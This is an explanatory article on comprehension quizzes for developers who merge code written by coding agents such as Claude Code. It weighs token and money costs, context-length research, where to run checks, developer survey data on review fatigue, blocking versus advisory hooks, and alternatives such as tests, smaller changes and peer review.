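| Total tokens | 4,200 | 33,000 |

In the 200,000-token window that Anthropic's simulation uses, one check takes up about 2% and ten take up about 17%. Better questions use more tokens. To ask what the change could break elsewhere, the agent has to read other files, which take 1,100 to 2,400 tokens each in the simulation. If it reads three new files of 1,800 tokens for every check, ten checks take up 87,000 tokens, or 44% of the window.

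When the context window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, it then re-reads up to five recently modified files, but includes only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. A quiz takes up context, so this happens sooner, and the summary may leave out the rejected approaches that made the session a good source of questions.

Checks cost little money. Model providers cache recently processed text for a limited time so that they can reuse it cheaply. In an example in Anthropic's hook documentation, a developer resumes a session of 182,340 tokens after 90 minutes, and putting the conversation back in the cache costs about $1.14. At that rate, re-caching the 33,000 tokens from ten checks would cost about 21 cents.

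### Do longer contexts make the agent worse?

Extra text can make a model less accurate even if the text is harmless. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models solved problems less well as the input grew, even when they could still find the information they needed. One test added only blank space, up to 30,000 tokens, which is close to the total for ten checks. However, the two models in that test were small and are now old.

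Results with code are mixed. *RepoReasoner* (2026) gave models either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of code from a project and asked them to predict a program's output. With more code, two of the larger models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-235B, did slightly better, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, and a smaller model trained for coding fell from 40.4% to 37.8%. The extra code may have included useful material as well as distractions, whereas an old quiz contains little that the agent needs for its next task. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on managing coding agents' context, concludes from earlier research that duplicate and outdated text can make a model use the rest of its context less effectively. Rereading a diff for a quiz adds a duplicate to the context, and that copy is out of date as soon as the agent edits the code.

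The number of steps in a task may matter more than the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on decision-making tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36%. Padding the context made agents do worse at every length, but their odds fell no faster as tasks got longer. The drop was about 33% per doubling, and the difference from 36% could easily be due to chance. When the researchers shortened the context instead, the odds fell by about 50% per doubling.

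If this holds for coding agents, a quiz would make the agent slightly less reliable but wouldn't make long tasks fail sooner. Removing earlier parts of the conversation to make room for the quiz could do more harm than the quiz itself. None of these experiments included a quiz, and current models may perform better with long contexts. One check per session is probably harmless, but checking after every edit is harder to justify.

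### Where to run the check

The agent that wrote the change knows the developer's intent, but it may repeat its own mistakes in the answer key.

A subagent, a second agent with its own context window, keeps most of the reading out of the main session. In Anthropic's simulation, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary. For the shop's quiz, a subagent could read the diff and the three surrounding files and return only the questions and the answer key. If the main agent then gave the quiz, each check would add about 1,400 tokens to the session instead of 8,600. The subagent would process about 11,000 tokens of its own, because it also loads the project's instructions and a list of tools. The team would therefore use less of the main session's context but might not spend less money.

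The developer Nick Tune uses a subagent for automatic code review, partly because he doesn't want the main agent to review its own work. The subagent starts without the earlier conversation, so it doesn't inherit mistaken assumptions from there, but it also has no information about the developer's intent unless the main agent passes it on. If both agents run on the same model, they are likely to share many of the same errors. One of Tune's reviews took 52 seconds, and some take a few minutes.

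Tune starts his reviews with a Stop hook, which runs when Claude finishes responding. This can be too early, because Claude may have stopped only to ask a question, or too late, because Claude sometimes commits the code before it stops. A quiz triggered this way would have the same problems, so a hook on the commit command is better.

The questions themselves can also stay out of the session if the hook's script shows them on a local web page. On macOS and Linux, a hook can't ask them in the terminal because Claude Code runs it without access to one. The script would need a longer time limit than the default, since Claude Code otherwise cancels this kind of hook after ten minutes.

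A check that runs on the pull request adds nothing to the session. IslandBytes, the developer of Commit Comprehension Gate, estimates that the tool costs about $0.01 for a diff under 2 KB, $0.04 for one of 2 to 6 KB and $0.07 for one of 6 to 12 KB, and that a typical pull request costs $0.05 to $0.10. Retries are free, but each new commit triggers another call to the model, so a medium-sized pull request with five later commits would cost about $0.24. The drawback is that the model sees only the diff.

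The agent can pass on much of what it knows in a short record of intent, which it adds to the pull request before the session ends. For the payment retry with a background queue, the record might be:

- Request: retry failed card payments.
- Chosen approach: retry from a background queue.
- Rejected approach: retry while the customer waits, because the page could time out.
- Assumption: the bank ignores a repeated request for the same payment.
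- Not tested: a reply from the bank that never arrives.

This record takes about 100 tokens and gives an outside process enough to write a good question, such as "What happens if the bank doesn't ignore repeated requests?" The developer should check the first line herself, because the agent may have misunderstood her. The record is useful for choosing questions but shouldn't be used to grade the answers.

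| Where the check runs | What the question writer knows | Tokens added to the session per check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the session | Request, dropped approaches and code | About 3,200, or 8,600 with three more files | May repeat the agent's mistakes |
| In a subagent | Code it reads, plus anything the main agent passes on | About 1,400 | Often uses the same model |
| On the pull request | Often only the diff | None | Doesn't know the intent |
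| On the pull request, with a record of intent | Diff, request and stated assumptions | About 100 | The record may be wrong or incomplete |

### The developer's time

Model fees are tiny compared with the cost of the developer's time. If that time costs $60 an hour, a five-minute quiz costs $5 in time. For a team with 200 pull requests a month, quizzes on all of them would cost $1,000 in time and at most about $20 in model fees at IslandBytes' typical price. Failed attempts and rereading add more time, as in the VibeCheck experiment, where the gate added about 16 minutes to a 48-minute task.

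Developers already have trouble reviewing all the code their agents write. In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, half of them daily. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

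Agents also ask for permission to take actions such as running a command or reading a sensitive file. The survey covered seven types of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one of them without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). Knowing the risks evidently isn't enough to make people look closely, although heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

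A quiz is harder to click through than a permission request, but it is one more interruption. In the survey, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. People who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were also more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, though the correlation is weak (0.22) and doesn't show which causes which. Still, adding a quiz to every commit could wear people out and make their answers less careful. Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time.

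Respondents reported their own habits, and the sample isn't representative. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast, and may have removed some honest answers or kept some false ones. The survey didn't ask about comprehension quizzes, but it gives a good idea of how little spare attention people would have for them.

### When to ask

Suppose the shop's developer merges 12 agent-written changes a day. If each gets a five-minute quiz, she spends an hour a day on quizzes. The team needs rules that save most of this time but still require a quiz on the payment retry.

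The best rule is to check every change in a high-risk area, such as payments, access rights, data deletion or database migrations, however small. Developers seem likely to accept this, since 65% of those in the survey wanted an agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code. A script can find these changes by comparing the diff with the team's list of relevant folders. It will miss indirect changes, such as a new default timeout in a shared file that the payment code also uses. A Claude Code subagent that inspects the code when a hook runs might catch them, but Anthropic calls this feature experimental and recommends ordinary scripts for production work.

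Size and novelty are weaker signs of risk, but they suggest that the developer will find a change hard to understand. The skill by noobygains calls for a check when a change touches three or more files, contains a non-trivial algorithm or adds a new module. A team could also check changes that use an unfamiliar library or affect code whose author has left. If size is the only criterion, people can avoid the quiz by splitting their changes.

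Checking some of the remaining changes at random makes it harder to predict which ones will get a quiz. If the team checks one change in ten, and a developer merges n changes that she doesn't understand, the chance that at least one of them gets a quiz is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each change has a 10% chance of being checked, the chance that at least one is checked is 65% for ten changes and 88% for 20. Any single change still has a 90% chance of going unchecked, so random sampling can't protect the payment code. It does give a fairer picture of how well the team understands its everyday changes than quizzes on risky code can.

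Another way to save time is to quiz the developer once at the end of a task instead of at every commit. A single quiz interrupts her less and can cover how the commits work together. But if she misunderstood the first commit, the agent may have built five more on top of it by then. For a long task in a risky area, it makes sense to ask early about the design and again before the merge.

The shop could combine these rules as follows:

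| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| Payments, access rights, data deletion or migrations | Always, and it blocks the merge |
| Other large or unfamiliar changes | One advisory quiz at the end of the task |
| Other changes that will last | One in ten, at random |
| Throwaway scripts and prototypes | None |

If two of the day's 12 changes are risky and the other 10 are small and routine, the developer takes about three quizzes and spends 15 minutes on them instead of an hour. Nobody has tested this combination, so the team should adjust it based on which quizzes reveal something.

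The team should also agree on rules for when to take a quiz, because developers who choose for themselves will probably base that choice more on habit than on the risk of the change. In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2.1%.

### Should the check block the change?

A faulty advisory check does less harm than a faulty blocking one, because the developer can ignore a bad question and carry on. But she can also ignore the whole quiz when she is in a hurry, which is when she is most likely to have skipped reading the code. A blocking check is therefore worth the trouble for changes that could do serious harm, as long as a colleague can override it in an emergency and record why.

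A team may think its check can block an action when the check is only advisory. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which changes what can happen next. It is easy to confuse the two when using Claude Code's hooks. On most events, if a hook's script crashes, times out or is missing from the path in the settings, the action goes ahead. The action usually also goes ahead if the script ends with exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure, because only code 2 reliably blocks it. Teams can change this by setting the hook's "onFailure" option to "block". They should then test the gate by failing the quiz on purpose, and again by temporarily renaming the script.

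### Alternatives to a quiz

The five minutes a developer spends on a quiz would sometimes be better spent on other measures.

If a change is too large to understand, it is better to make it smaller. The shop's developer could ask the agent for the retry logic first and the background queue in a second pull request. Each part is then easier to read, with or without a quiz. The total amount of code stays the same, though, and someone must still think about how the parts work together. The team can also ask whether it needs all the code. In the survey, 65% of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

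If the team already knows what could go wrong, a test is usually more useful than a question. A test for double charges takes longer to write than an answer to a question about them, but it runs on every later change and still works after the developer has left. Only 38% of the survey's respondents relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing an agent's code. However, a test doesn't give anyone the understanding needed to repair the code.

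A colleague is the better choice when the design is in doubt. A 15-minute conversation between two people takes half an hour of working time, six times as much as the quiz, but the colleague can object to the design and learn how the payment code works. Only 21% of respondents relied on another developer to review agent-written code, so many teams could do this more often for their riskiest changes.

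The shop can also limit the damage from a mistake. It could turn on the new retry for 1% of customers and watch for duplicate charges before giving it to everyone. In the survey, 34 of 175 answers about what would justify giving agents more independence mentioned limiting or undoing mistakes. A gradual rollout works well for faults that appear quickly and that the shop can reverse, but less well for deleted data or a leaked password.

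The developer can also write the code herself. About half of the respondents (51%) work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Writing a short but critical piece of payment code may take little longer than reading the agent's version, answering questions about it and correcting what she missed.
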